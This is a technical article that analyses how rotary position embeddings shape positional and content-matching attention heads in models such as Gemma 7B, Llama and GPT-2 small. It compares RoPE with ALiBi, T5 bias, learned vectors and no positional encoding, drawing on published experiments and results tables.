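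The researchers checked the pulse condition in the three large models by adding up the cosines of the pairs that contribute most in the relevant heads, and found a similar spike. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about embeddings. They added the shared component by hand, kept the key weights fixed and trained the two layers in separate stages. Their theorem shows that these conditions are enough for a positional head to form, but it doesn't explain why real embeddings end up on a cone.

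Trained models also make little use of their ability to attend at any distance. Some heads in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B favour a distance of more than 500 tokens, but they put only about 0.1% of their attention on that distance, though this is still five times what uniform attention over 5,000 tokens would give. The researchers found no such heads in Gemma 7B. They did not examine distances between 5 and 500 tokens, where content and position are too hard to separate.

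### How closely does Gemma 7B follow it?

Barbero and colleagues first noticed Gemma's positional heads by their norms. Of the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 5 and 8 have unusually large norms in the fast pairs, especially in the keys. Head 5 is a diagonal head, and head 8 is a previous-token head. The researchers report that they could find positional heads very consistently by looking for heavy use of the highest frequencies.

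One test of whether these heads follow the construction compares their logits with the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, which only perfectly aligned vectors reach. The published numbers cover the start token and seven tokens after it. In head 5 and in another diagonal head in the last layer, the logit for a token's own position reaches roughly 70 to 90% of the bound.

The previous-token head fits much less well:

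| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 76.5 | 79.1 | 102.4 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Logit for the previous token | 31.0 | 35.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Share of the bound | 41% | 45% | 18% | 32% | 35% | 31% | 24% |
| Logit for the token itself | 3.3 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The researchers expected a larger gap here because the head must also learn the one-step rotation, and they still regard the alignment as support for their claim that Gemma learns a construction very similar to theirs. The alignment is certainly better than chance, since two random vectors with 256 dimensions typically reach about 6% of the bound. But the shares are only approximate. The bound seems to use each token's own key, since the start token has a bound but no previous token. It should use the previous token's key, whose length may differ.

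For attention, the margin between scores matters more than the share of the bound. In every column, the previous token's score is at least 10.6 higher than the current token's, which gives it at least about 40,000 times the weight. So the head works very well despite the loose fit.

Gemma's head separates the previous token from the current one better than the theorem's construction would. In the construction, the current token is one step away from the target, and no pair's cosine falls below 0.54 after one step, so the current token's logit would be at least 54% of the previous token's. In Gemma's head it never exceeds 25%, so the head must also be doing something that the construction doesn't.

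One possibility is the arrangement that Jonasson found in Phi-1. Suppose that the fast pairs contribute $P$ at the target, and that badly aligned slow pairs subtract $P/2$ from every nearby token. The subtraction doesn't affect the softmax, but it lowers the peak to a third of the bound. The token itself would get about 8% of the peak if $P$ came from the fastest pair alone, and about 24% if it came equally from the four fastest. In Gemma's head, the peak also averages about a third of the bound, and in most columns the token's own share of the peak is between 8% and 24%. The published logits can't confirm that Gemma's head works this way, because they are totals over all the pairs, and a head that lets some content through could produce similar numbers.

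The better fit of the diagonal heads is weaker evidence than it appears, because a diagonal head compares a query and a key that come from the same residual-stream vector. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are similar, the query and key match for every token, even when different tokens have very different queries. Such a head needs rotation mainly to choose between copies of the same token. In head 5, the bound ranges from about 122 to 484 across the tokens, so its queries and keys are clearly not one constant vector. A previous-token head can't rely on this match, since its query and key come from different tokens.

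Jonasson tests the one-step rotation more directly. If a head follows the construction, the angle between query and key in each pair, before RoPE is applied, should equal that pair's frequency. In Phi-1's fastest pair, the heads with the largest norms cluster around 1 radian, the angle needed for attention to peak one token back. This doesn't hold in the slow pairs, where large norms mostly occur with the strongly negative contributions described above.

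The evidence supports a looser version of the claim about Gemma. Its previous-token head relies on fast pairs, and heads of this kind in Gemma have nearly constant queries or keys. The exact vectors of Theorem 5.3 are a simplified model of such a head, and the trained head differs from them in ways that help it.

### Diagonal heads in other models

Barbero and colleagues also found a diagonal head in Llama 3.1 8B, although that model has a base of 500,000 and a training context of 128,000 tokens. The head is in the last layer, and its queries have much larger norms in the fast pairs than those of the other three heads in its group. All four heads in a group share keys, so the diagonal pattern must come from the queries. The researchers do not compare this head with the bound.

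They suggested that diagonal heads might be a training "bug" in Gemma. Cheng and colleagues also found heads in Qwen2.5-7B that attend mainly to their own token, so a quirk of one training run now looks unlikely. A diagonal head multiplies the token's vector by $W_O W_V$ and adds the result to the residual stream, which the residual stream doesn't do by itself. But the MLP in the same layer also transforms each token separately, and nobody has yet shown what a model gains by using an attention head for this.

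## How does a head match content when every query and key is rotated?

Unlike a positional head, a content head that attends to names should give a name the same logit whether it is five tokens back or five thousand. With RoPE, no head can do this exactly, because every pair of dimensions rotates. A head can come closest by matching content in pairs that rotate too slowly for distance to matter much.

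In Gemma 7B, a head can match content with little effect from distance. The slowest pair of dimensions rotates by about 49 degrees over the model's context of 8,000 tokens. If a query and a matching key are aligned in that pair at distance zero, a match at the far end of the context still gets 65% of that score. The head can reduce this loss by starting the two 25 degrees apart, so that the rotation first brings them into alignment and then moves them apart again. The score then never falls below 91% of its maximum.

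Fast pairs interfere with such a head. Suppose a query should match one key better than another. The better key's lead at a given distance is its logit minus the other key's. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) call it a "semantic reversal" when a change in distance alone makes this lead negative. Over a long text, the fast pairs' contribution to the lead averages nearly zero, but its variance over distance is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k A_k^2$, where the $A_k$ are the amplitudes of the pairs' waves. Wu, Du and Peng prove bounds on the mean and variance for any fixed query and keys, then approximate the distribution by a bell curve.

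Suppose the slow pairs give the better key a steady lead of $s$. Under this approximation, fast pairs with $\sqrt{\sum_k A_k^2} = s$ reverse the ranking at about 8% of distances. Halving their amplitudes reduces this to about 0.2%. A content head therefore works best when its queries and keys have small components in the fast pairs.

### Where trained models put their norm

Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B. In every layer, the average norms of queries and keys are much larger in the slow pairs than in the fast ones, and only the first and last layers make much use of the fast pairs. Within the slow pairs, individual heads concentrate their norm in a few narrow bands. The queries keep nearly the same profile whether the input is Shakespeare, Italian, Chinese, Python code or arithmetic.

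Llama 3.1 8B has the same preference. Its bands begin at a frequency of about 0.00027 radians per token (the paper rounds this to 0.0001), compared with about 0.0006 in Gemma. Because the two models' bases differ by a factor of 50, these fairly similar frequencies fall at quite different places in the list of pairs. The researchers infer that a larger base gives the model more pairs that are slow enough to be useful.

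Value vectors show no such pattern in either model. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, which suggests that the rotation is responsible. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, looked for the same contrast between models. They measured the norm of each query and key coordinate over a passage, and called a norm massive if it was more than five times the average for its head. In the RoPE models they examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, massive values cluster at similar coordinates across heads. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which don't use RoPE, have no such clusters. The closest comparison is between GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The researchers describe the two as differing only in RoPE, but the published GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, several times as many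 as GPT-Neo.

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) trained a single attention head on a task where position is irrelevant. The head learns a set of queries, keys and values, and must use each query to retrieve the matching value from a random subset. With RoPE, training made the fast dimensions of the queries and keys small. Removing those dimensions after training barely changed the loss, while removing the slow ones raised it sharply. Neither effect appeared without RoPE. Under RoPE, the need to retrieve at varying distances is therefore enough to make a head concentrate the norm of its queries and keys in the slow dimensions, though a toy task can't show that this is the only reason language models do so.

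The exact profile varies between models. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) repeats the survey on a RoPE model with 124 million parameters. Again only a sparse set of frequencies has high norms, but the pattern differs visibly from Gemma's. An otherwise comparable model whose encoding is designed to separate content from position has high norms in the fast frequencies in every layer except the first.

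### The apostrophe head

A norm survey can't show what a head does with a slow pair, so Barbero and colleagues analyzed the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Gemma splits "I'm" into "I", an apostrophe and "m", and the head makes "m" attend to the apostrophe. Other tokens attend to BOS, the marker at the start of the text.

In their example, the logit is about 7 for an apostrophe one place back and about 2 for BOS. All other tokens get between 0 and −12. The apostrophe therefore gets about 150 times the attention weight of BOS when it is in the right place, and BOS wins when there isn't one. (Why a head needs such a resting place is a matter for softmax.)

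Most of the norm is in pair 119 of 128, which rotates by about 0.0002 radians per token. In this pair, all tokens except BOS have nearly the same query and nearly the same key:

| | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Other tokens | (−4.1, 11.3) | (11.2, −3.5) |
| BOS | (0.7, −1.9) | (−2.5, 1.3) |

The causal mask lets BOS attend only to itself, so the BOS query makes no difference. In this pair, an ordinary query has a dot product of about −85.5 with an ordinary key and +24.9 with the BOS key. After the usual division by 16, these contribute −5.3 and +1.6 to the logits. This pair alone adds almost 7 more to the logit for BOS than to the logit for an ordinary key.

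That includes apostrophes, if they share the ordinary key. The other pairs must then add about 12 to an apostrophe's logit to bring it up to 7. Barbero and colleagues point to the fastest pairs, which are visibly active in apostrophes' keys. These pairs can detect content and position together. If only apostrophes have long keys in the fast pairs, and each of those keys lines up with a query one step later, other tokens don't match, and neither do apostrophes further back.

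So in this head, the slow pair only distinguishes BOS from other tokens, while fast pairs seem to detect the apostrophe. A fast pair can carry content well if the head uses that content at only one distance, but it becomes unreliable when the distance varies.

How long does the slow pair's distinction last? RoPE rotates the pair by less than a fifth of a degree over the 16 or so tokens of the example, so we can treat the vectors above as the unrotated ones. Applying the paper's rotation to them gives these contributions to the logit:

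| Distance in tokens | Other token | BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | +1.6 |
| 4,000 | −8.8 | +2.1 |
| 8,000 | −6.6 | +1.3 |
| 12,000 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 16,000 | +6.3 | −1.7 |

The contribution of BOS changes sign at a distance of about 11,300 tokens, and that of an ordinary token at about 12,100. Both distances are beyond Gemma's context, within which this pair always contributes at least 6.6 more for BOS than for an ordinary token. At 16,000 tokens, the pair favors the ordinary token instead. Barbero and colleagues also expect the mechanism to break on long enough texts, and they support this with a theorem.

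### Must a content head fail on a long text?

By Theorem 6.1, if a head has a single RoPE pair and the text is long enough, no choice of queries and keys lets the head give a target token nearly all its attention for every arrangement of the tokens.

The proof uses two facts. Repeated rotation by RoPE's frequency comes arbitrarily close to every angle, given enough steps, and a token can receive more than half of the attention only if its logit is the highest.

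Suppose that the head attends to the target successfully and that the target's logit is positive. Swapping the target with another token can move it to a distance where the rotation makes the target's logit negative. If another token now has a higher logit, the head has failed. Otherwise, every other logit must be negative too, and a second swap can move one of those tokens to a distance where its logit is positive and therefore higher than the target's. If the target's logit was negative or zero at the start, the second kind of swap is enough to make the head fail. Longer queries and keys don't help, because they enlarge the wrong scores along with the right ones.

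The proof doesn't cover real heads, which have many pairs, but the argument can be extended to them. For a fixed query and key, the logit is a sum of waves, each of which averages zero over long distances. Unless the sum is zero at every distance, it therefore can't stay positive or stay negative as the distance grows. This provides the distances that the swaps need. Adding pairs can move the failure to longer distances but can't prevent it.

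However, the theorem sets no limit on how long the text has to be, which makes it less relevant to actual models. Within Gemma's context, a head can match content in the slowest pair and lose no more than 9% of the score. The theorem also shows only that the head fails on some arrangement of the tokens, not how common such arrangements are. It assumes that a token keeps the same query and key when it is swapped to another position. This is true in the first layer, but in later layers the residual stream also contains information from the surrounding tokens, so the query and key may change when the token moves.

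Barbero and colleagues conclude that RoPE "lacks robust semantic channels". That is right for texts of unlimited length, but in a model with a fixed context, how robust the channels are depends on how far the slowest pairs turn within that context. This becomes a practical problem when developers lengthen the context without slowing the rotation. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over 128,000 tokens.

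Wu and colleagues try to replace "long enough" with an actual limit. As the text grows, more pairs turn often enough to count as fast, so fewer can keep a preference steady. But a head also needs fast pairs for a one-token shift to change its score noticeably. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison of two keys can't be both steady and sensitive to such shifts. Either the ranking reverses at more than a chosen share of distances, or no one-token shift changes the difference between the two scores by more than a chosen amount.

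This result holds even when norms differ across frequencies, as they do in real heads. But it limits only one comparison within one head, so a model can avoid the conflict by giving the two jobs to different heads. Gemma does this to some extent, with its previous-token head in the fast pairs and its content matching elsewhere. The researchers suggest designs in which heads have complementary roles.

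### What happens without the fast or the slow pairs?

If content heads can't use their fast pairs over long distances, those dimensions should be dispensable. Chiang and Yogatama tested this on three models with 128 dimensions per head. Each model answered questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They masked some dimensions in the heads that attend strongly from the question and the output back to the documents and instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three positions of the relevant document.

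| Masked dimensions | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

A quarter of each retrieval head's dimensions contribute almost nothing to this task, which is a substantial loss when the head has only 128. The loss comes from RoPE rather than the task, since the head used all its dimensions in the toy experiment without RoPE.

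The damage from masking the slow dimensions is harder to interpret, because they have the largest norms and removing them would disturb the logits badly whatever their function. The effect of distance is more informative. In Llama, masking the 16 slowest dimensions reduces accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer is in the first document, but raises it slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when the answer is in the last document, right before the question. OLMo shows a milder version of the same contrast, as we would expect if the slow pairs serve long-distance matching in particular. In Qwen, however, accuracy drops to about 20% wherever the answer is.

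Jin and colleagues make a larger claim, that massive values serve to understand the given text and matter much less for recalling facts from training. While each model read its prompt, they replaced the largest entries of its queries and keys with an average value. The scores are percentages:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
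| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Accuracy at retrieving a passkey hidden in filler text fell from 100% to between 0 and 9%. Factual recall held up better, but it still lost up to 30 points, which is too much to call "subtle", as the paper does.

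The film review results are also hard to interpret. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so a model that scores 2% has probably stopped giving usable answers, rather than just misunderstood the reviews. Other measurements support this, since they show that Llama's output became highly repetitive on this dataset. The control condition is also weak. Replacing the smallest entries with an average left the scores almost unchanged, but it hardly changes the vectors. A fairer control would disturb other coordinates by the same total amount.

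One of their experiments does support the idea that disrupting massive values specifically impairs the use of context. The researchers told the models that geography had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States. Intact models' accuracy fell to about 50%. Models with disrupted massive values did better than chance, apparently because the false statement influenced them less.

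Even so, the loss of context doesn't necessarily mean that the massive values match content. In the apostrophe head, deleting pair 119 would lower the attention score of BOS by 1.6 and raise that of every other token by 5.3. The head would then attend to ordinary tokens when it should attend to BOS, and would write their information into the residual stream. If this happened in many heads at once, the model might fail to use its context for that reason alone.

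Wu and colleagues intervened more gently. For each of 49 long-context task settings, they used stored queries and keys to estimate whether reversals or weak sensitivity to position was the greater danger. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation where the danger was reversals, and strengthened them where it was weak sensitivity, changing only the heads that mattered for the task. Accuracy improved in 63% of the settings for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 points, and in 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 25 points. But these are the best results among several strengths tried on the same examples, so chance must account for part of the gains. The diagnosis is more stable, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two models' rankings of the settings. Reasoning tasks were generally more prone to reversals, and retrieval among many keys was more prone to weak sensitivity to position.

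### Slow pairs can carry position too

Jonasson gives a different, positional explanation for the large norms in the slow pairs. Like the slow pair in the Phi-1 head, a pair that never completes a turn within the context can keep the scores of distant tokens low throughout it. In Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only about 30% of the pairs are this slow, but they include between 92% and 97% of the pairs with unusually long average keys.

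That Phi-1 head also resembles the apostrophe head. Its dominant slow pair gives a negative score to all but two of more than 800 tokens. Those two, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, receive much of the attention.

Gemma's pair 119 also meets Jonasson's definition. The contribution of an ordinary token starts at −5.3, falls to −8.8 and returns to −5.3 only at a distance of about 9,000 tokens, just past the end of the context. The pair therefore separates BOS from the other tokens and also lowers the scores of distant tokens by up to 3.5 relative to near ones. Barbero and colleagues describe only the separation of BOS.

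More direct evidence comes from *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which made RoPE's frequencies trainable in models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Training left the fast pairs nearly unchanged and pushed most of the slow ones towards no rotation at all, as expected if the slow pairs match content. But one slow pair kept rotating and came to dominate the logits. Its contribution depends almost entirely on distance and penalises distant tokens. Its period was about 2.2 times the training length in all six runs compared, including some with training texts two and four times as long.

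With a period of 2.2 training lengths, the pair makes slightly less than half a turn over the longest training text. That fits the theory in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, which defines a frequency's "field" as the distance over which it makes half a turn. The best frequency in this theory is the one that separates positions best among those whose field is wide enough for the dependencies in the data. Within half a turn, a cosine can fall steadily, giving each distance a different score.

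In standard RoPE models, Karypis and colleagues found no single dominant pair, only weaker positional contributions from several. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) locates a "global positional band" in models trained on 2,048-token texts. The band's periods are 2,650 and 3,533 tokens with a base of 10,000, and 2,650 and 4,080 tokens with a base of a million, although different pairs produce them. The band therefore depends on the length of the training texts, not on a fixed place in the list of pairs.

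Pairs that rotate more slowly than this band are better candidates for pure content matching. Karypis and colleagues cite an experiment by Oka and colleagues, who stopped rotating such pairs in trained models and lost little performance. Chiang and Yogatama showed by masking dimensions that the slowest ones matter a great deal for retrieval. The experiments used different models, but if the slowest pairs matter and their rotation doesn't, those pairs must contribute mainly through what the tokens are.

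## What does the same head cost under other positional encodings?

With RoPE, attending to the previous token takes one first-layer head with moderate norms in a few fast pairs. Other encodings can require more layers and heads for the same attention pattern.

### Learned position vectors in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads, learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the residual stream before the first layer. If token $j$ has the content vector $e_j$ and the position vector $p_j$, and we write $M$ for $W_Q^T W_K$ and ignore normalisation, a first-layer logit has four parts:

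$$a_{ij} = e_i^T M e_j + e_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M e_j + p_i^T M p_j.$$

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to compare encodings. In a previous-token head, the last part has to outweigh the others and peak at $j = i-1$.

Position vectors made of fast and slow sine waves allow this, because $M$ can rotate them by one step. GPT-2's learned vectors are less suitable because, along their three main directions, they form a helix on which neighbouring positions lie close together. If the helix made ten full turns over the 1,024 positions, neighbours would be 3.5 degrees apart, and a query pointing at the previous token's place on the circle would give the tokens on either side of it 99.8% of the top score.

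GPT-2 small doesn't seem to depend on such exact position information. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten tokens in a row share one vector, hardly changes the model's output or the attention patterns of its main previous-token heads. Performance starts to degrade only with groups of 50 to 100.

The missing precision comes from the causal mask. Some early heads attend roughly equally to all earlier tokens. Each token has one more predecessor than the token before it, so the outputs of these heads drift steadily along the text. We can isolate this drift by giving the model a single token repeated 1,024 times. In later layers, the residual stream then forms another helix, in nearly the same subspace as the first but with a different shape, and the choice of token makes little difference.

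The rougher previous-token heads, such as 2.2 and 3.3 (layer and head, both counted from zero), use this second helix in an unexpected way. Their queries point along the helix's tangent at the current position, not at the place of the previous token. Nearby tokens therefore score higher the later they come. On a circle of radius $r$ with an angle $g$ between neighbours, the two methods separate neighbouring tokens by

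$$r(1-\cos g) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} r g^2 \;\text{ (pointing at the target)}, \qquad r \sin g \approx r g \;\text{ (along the tangent)}.$$

With ten turns, the tangent gives a margin about 33 times as large.

A score that rises with position favours later tokens. The causal mask removes the future tokens, and the head's weights give a low score to any key that matches the current token, so the previous token is the latest one with a normal score. In both heads, the distance with the second-most attention still gets about a third as much as the previous token.

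In head 4.11, it gets only 1%, because this head has a different mechanism. Its raw logits show a bright line just below the diagonal, whereas the rougher heads have a dark line on the diagonal. It seems to combine what six rougher heads have already written into the residual stream about each token's predecessor. Averaging the position information in groups of ten just before head 2.2 makes that head fail, but doing the same just before head 4.11 causes little damage. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts head 4.11 even when the position vectors are intact. The head also has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row, as we would expect if it recognises the predecessor partly by which token it is.

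GPT-2 small's sharpest previous-token head is therefore in the fifth layer and relies on at least six other heads, while Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer. Learned position vectors don't necessarily require this many heads. Training could in principle have given GPT-2 small vectors with faster waves, and one first-layer head would then have been enough.

### Separating position from content

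The helix suggests a general way to measure how much of a head's attention comes from position. Split each key into a part $P_j$ that depends only on the position and a remainder $E_j$. The exponential in the softmax turns the sum into a product, so the attention weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \pi_{i\ell}\, c_{i\ell}}, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot P_j}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{q_i \cdot P_\ell}}, \qquad c_{ij} = e^{q_i \cdot E_j}.$$

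The weights $\pi_{ij}$ are the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, they are the attention weights the head would have if all the tokens were the same. The factor $c_{ij}$ raises or lowers them according to content.

The first layer of GPT-2 small has three heads whose kernels fall off sharply, seven whose kernels decline slowly and two with nearly uniform kernels. These shapes change little from one query to another. Heads that otherwise look alike can have different kernels. For example, heads 0.1 and 0.5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 has a declining kernel and mostly finds nearby copies, while 0.5 finds them almost equally well at any distance. The third and fourth layers have especially many sharp kernels and contain five of the six rougher previous-token heads.

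In later layers the split is only a heuristic. We can estimate $P_j$ by averaging a head's keys at position $j$ over about 500 texts, but this assumes that content doesn't vary systematically with position.

A previous-token head needs a kernel that peaks one token back. If the queries and keys are constant, RoPE allows a peak at any distance. So does T5's learned bias, a table of numbers that the model adds to the logits according to distance. A large enough number for distance 1 makes a previous-token head without using any of the head's query and key dimensions. But in a measurement by Press and colleagues, cited by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, this bias made training and inference almost two times slower than with absolute position vectors.

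### What a fixed penalty can single out

ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, replaces the learned table with a straight line. Each head subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j).$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads, but training doesn't change it. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), which introduced the method, gives a layer with eight heads the slopes 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

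The kernel is proportional to $e^{-m(i-j)}$, so it always peaks at the current token. On a long text with constant queries and keys, the current token gets $1-e^{-m}$ of the attention, and the previous token gets $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$, which is never more than a quarter. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with ALiBi, the steepest slope $m$ in a 16-head layer is about 0.71, which gives the current token 51% and the previous token 25%.

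A head can do better by using content to suppress attention to its own token, as in GPT-2 small. With BLOOM's steepest slope, this raises the previous token's share of attention to about half. But the method fails on repeated tokens. In the text BOS, $x$, $x$, both copies of $x$ have the same key in the first layer because ALiBi adds nothing to the residual stream. The third token's logits for them therefore differ only by the penalty, so it must attend to itself more than to the second token, which gets less than half. Longer queries and keys don't help, because they change both logits equally, so no first-layer ALiBi head can be a reliable previous-token head, whatever its weights.

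A diagonal head is also limited on the same text, where the third token attends to itself with at most $1/(1+e^{-m})$ of its attention, or 67% when the slope $m$ is 0.71.

Barbero and colleagues left the analysis of ALiBi to future work, and few studies have examined its heads directly. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) compared models by how well they predict the time people take to read each word. Models with the same slope in every head predicted these times less well than the model with the usual mixture of slopes. The researchers think this is because different slopes suit links of different lengths, such as those between a verb and its nearby argument or between a pronoun and a person mentioned long before.

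Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When Attention Goes Blind* that in the steepest heads of a small BLOOM model, attention weights round to exactly zero from a distance of 124 tokens if content contributes nothing. In the flattest heads, this happens only from 22,358 tokens. The rounding is harmless in a head that relies only on the last few tokens, but it prevents a head from matching content further back.

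Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, reports that 31 to 44% of BLOOM's heads attend almost entirely to the first token and attributes this to steep slopes. But the paper's formula gives the affected heads the flattest slopes, down to 1/256. Flat slopes are also more plausible, because a slope of 0.71 would put a penalty of 71 on a first token 100 positions back, which few heads could overcome.

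Gu and colleagues compared encodings on a task that requires both content and position. A six-layer Transformer had to find two trigger words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them. The model learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy with RoPE. Absolute position vectors came second, and ALiBi did poorly. The T5-style bias failed entirely. Its table can represent any kernel, which sets how strongly a head attends at each distance before accounting for content, but this task needs a preferred distance that depends on the words. Previous-token heads ignore content, so the result is little evidence about them.

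### No positional encoding

Without any positional encoding (NoPE), the first-layer kernel is flat. Barbero and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 shows that such a head can produce neither a diagonal nor a previous-token pattern. The proof uses the same three-token text. Both copies of $x$ enter the head with the same vector, so their keys are identical and $a_{3,2} = a_{3,3}$. The third token's attention to itself is then

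$$\alpha_{3,3} = \frac{e^{a_{3,3}}}{e^{a_{3,1}} + 2e^{a_{3,3}}} = \frac{1}{e^{a_{3,1}-a_{3,3}} + 2} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The weight on the second token is the same as the weight on the first. A diagonal head would need the first weight to be close to 1, and a previous-token head would need the second to be close to 1. No choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can achieve either. With $n$ copies of a token, each copy gets a weight of less than $1/n$.

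The proof depends on the two copies having identical vectors. They do in the first layer, but may not after one layer of attention. If a first-layer head attends uniformly, its output for the second token is half BOS and half $x$, while its output for the third is one third BOS and two thirds $x$, so a second-layer head can distinguish the two copies.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, which introduces DroPE, proves that without a different token at the start, a sequence of identical tokens makes every head in every layer of a NoPE model attend uniformly. Each head averages identical vectors, so its output is the same at every position, and adding layers doesn't help.

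Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that with a start token (BOS), the first layer can recover every token's exact position. One head attends uniformly, with a value of 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. Its output at position $i$ is then $1/i$, which the MLP can convert to $i$. They also prove that from the second layer on, a head's logits can be the sum of a content term and a function of distance.

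For a previous-token head, one such function is $-c\,(i-1-j)^2$, where the constant $c$ sets the margin over the target's neighbours. Softmax ignores any term that depends only on $i$, so the head needs just two coordinates:

$$q_i = \big(2c(i-1),\; -c\big), \qquad k_j = \big(j,\; j^2\big).$$

This construction uses two layers, two heads and very few dimensions, but its keys contain huge numbers, such as 1,000,000 at position 1,000. By comparison, no pair in the Gemma 7B diagonal head has a norm above 10. The MLP also has to compute $j$ and $j^2$ very accurately. About one neuron of the simplest kind per position is enough to get every value exactly right, so 1,000 positions would take about a third of the 3,072 MLP neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small. Writing each position as a set of sine waves would avoid the huge numbers, but the MLP would still have to compute the sine values from $1/i$.

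That signal is hard to read at later positions. The difference between $1/i$ and the next value is about 0.009 at position 10, but only a millionth at position 1,000. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in language models, neighbouring values can become identical from around position 200. A network could preserve more detail by spreading the signal over many coordinates, but this would use more of its width.

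A head can also work without exact positions. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, observe that nearby tokens have similar vectors after one layer of causal attention, because attention has averaged over almost the same earlier tokens for each. In the simplest case, where attention is uniform and the value vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $i$ and $j < i$ is $\sqrt{j/i}$. The output at position 10 has a similarity of 0.949 with the output at position 9 and 0.894 with the output at position 8. At position 1,000, the similarities with the previous two outputs are 0.9995 and 0.9990.

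Similarity therefore rises towards the current token, like the score along GPT-2's helix, and a head that suppresses its own token would again attend most to the previous one. Here too, the differences shrink with position. Zuo and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small six-layer models on tasks such as adding or reversing numbers. In the token embeddings, the nearer of two earlier tokens was more similar to the current token about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer, the proportion rose to at least 97% in untrained models and to between 80 and 95% in trained ones.

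### What trained NoPE models pay

A good control for the role of the mask comes from Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained models that fill in missing words and have no causal mask. Without positional encoding, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 147, compared with about 4 for the same model with any of three encodings. With a causal mask, the difference almost disappears. The table gives their perplexities for models that predict the next token, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

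| Parameters | NoPE | Learned vectors | Sine-wave vectors | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350M | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760M | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3B | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

NoPE always ranks last, but its disadvantage against ALiBi falls from 11% to less than 5% as the models grow. We would expect this if recovering position takes a fairly fixed amount of depth and width, since that amount is a smaller share of a larger model.

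Haviv and colleagues trained small networks to predict a token's position from its residual stream at each layer. In the first layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE model, these probes did no better than chance. Within four layers they could predict position, and by the middle layer they did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. They were more accurate near the start of the text, which fits a signal that shrinks like $1/i$. The model also used the information, since shuffling the preceding tokens raised its loss from about 4 to about 11.

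One layer is enough to encode position, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem, but this model took up to four of its 24. Probing doesn't show whether a previous-token head needed those layers, because probes can find position in a model that hasn't learned to use it. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, a 2023 paper, reports that probes found position in a randomly initialised, frozen model with random inputs, and that they did better with more layers.

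For the previous-token head, the designs compare as follows:

| Encoding | Earliest layer for a sharp head | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| T5 bias | 1 | Slower training and inference |
| RoPE | 1 | Norm in a few fast pairs |
| Sine-wave vectors | 1 | Room in the residual stream |
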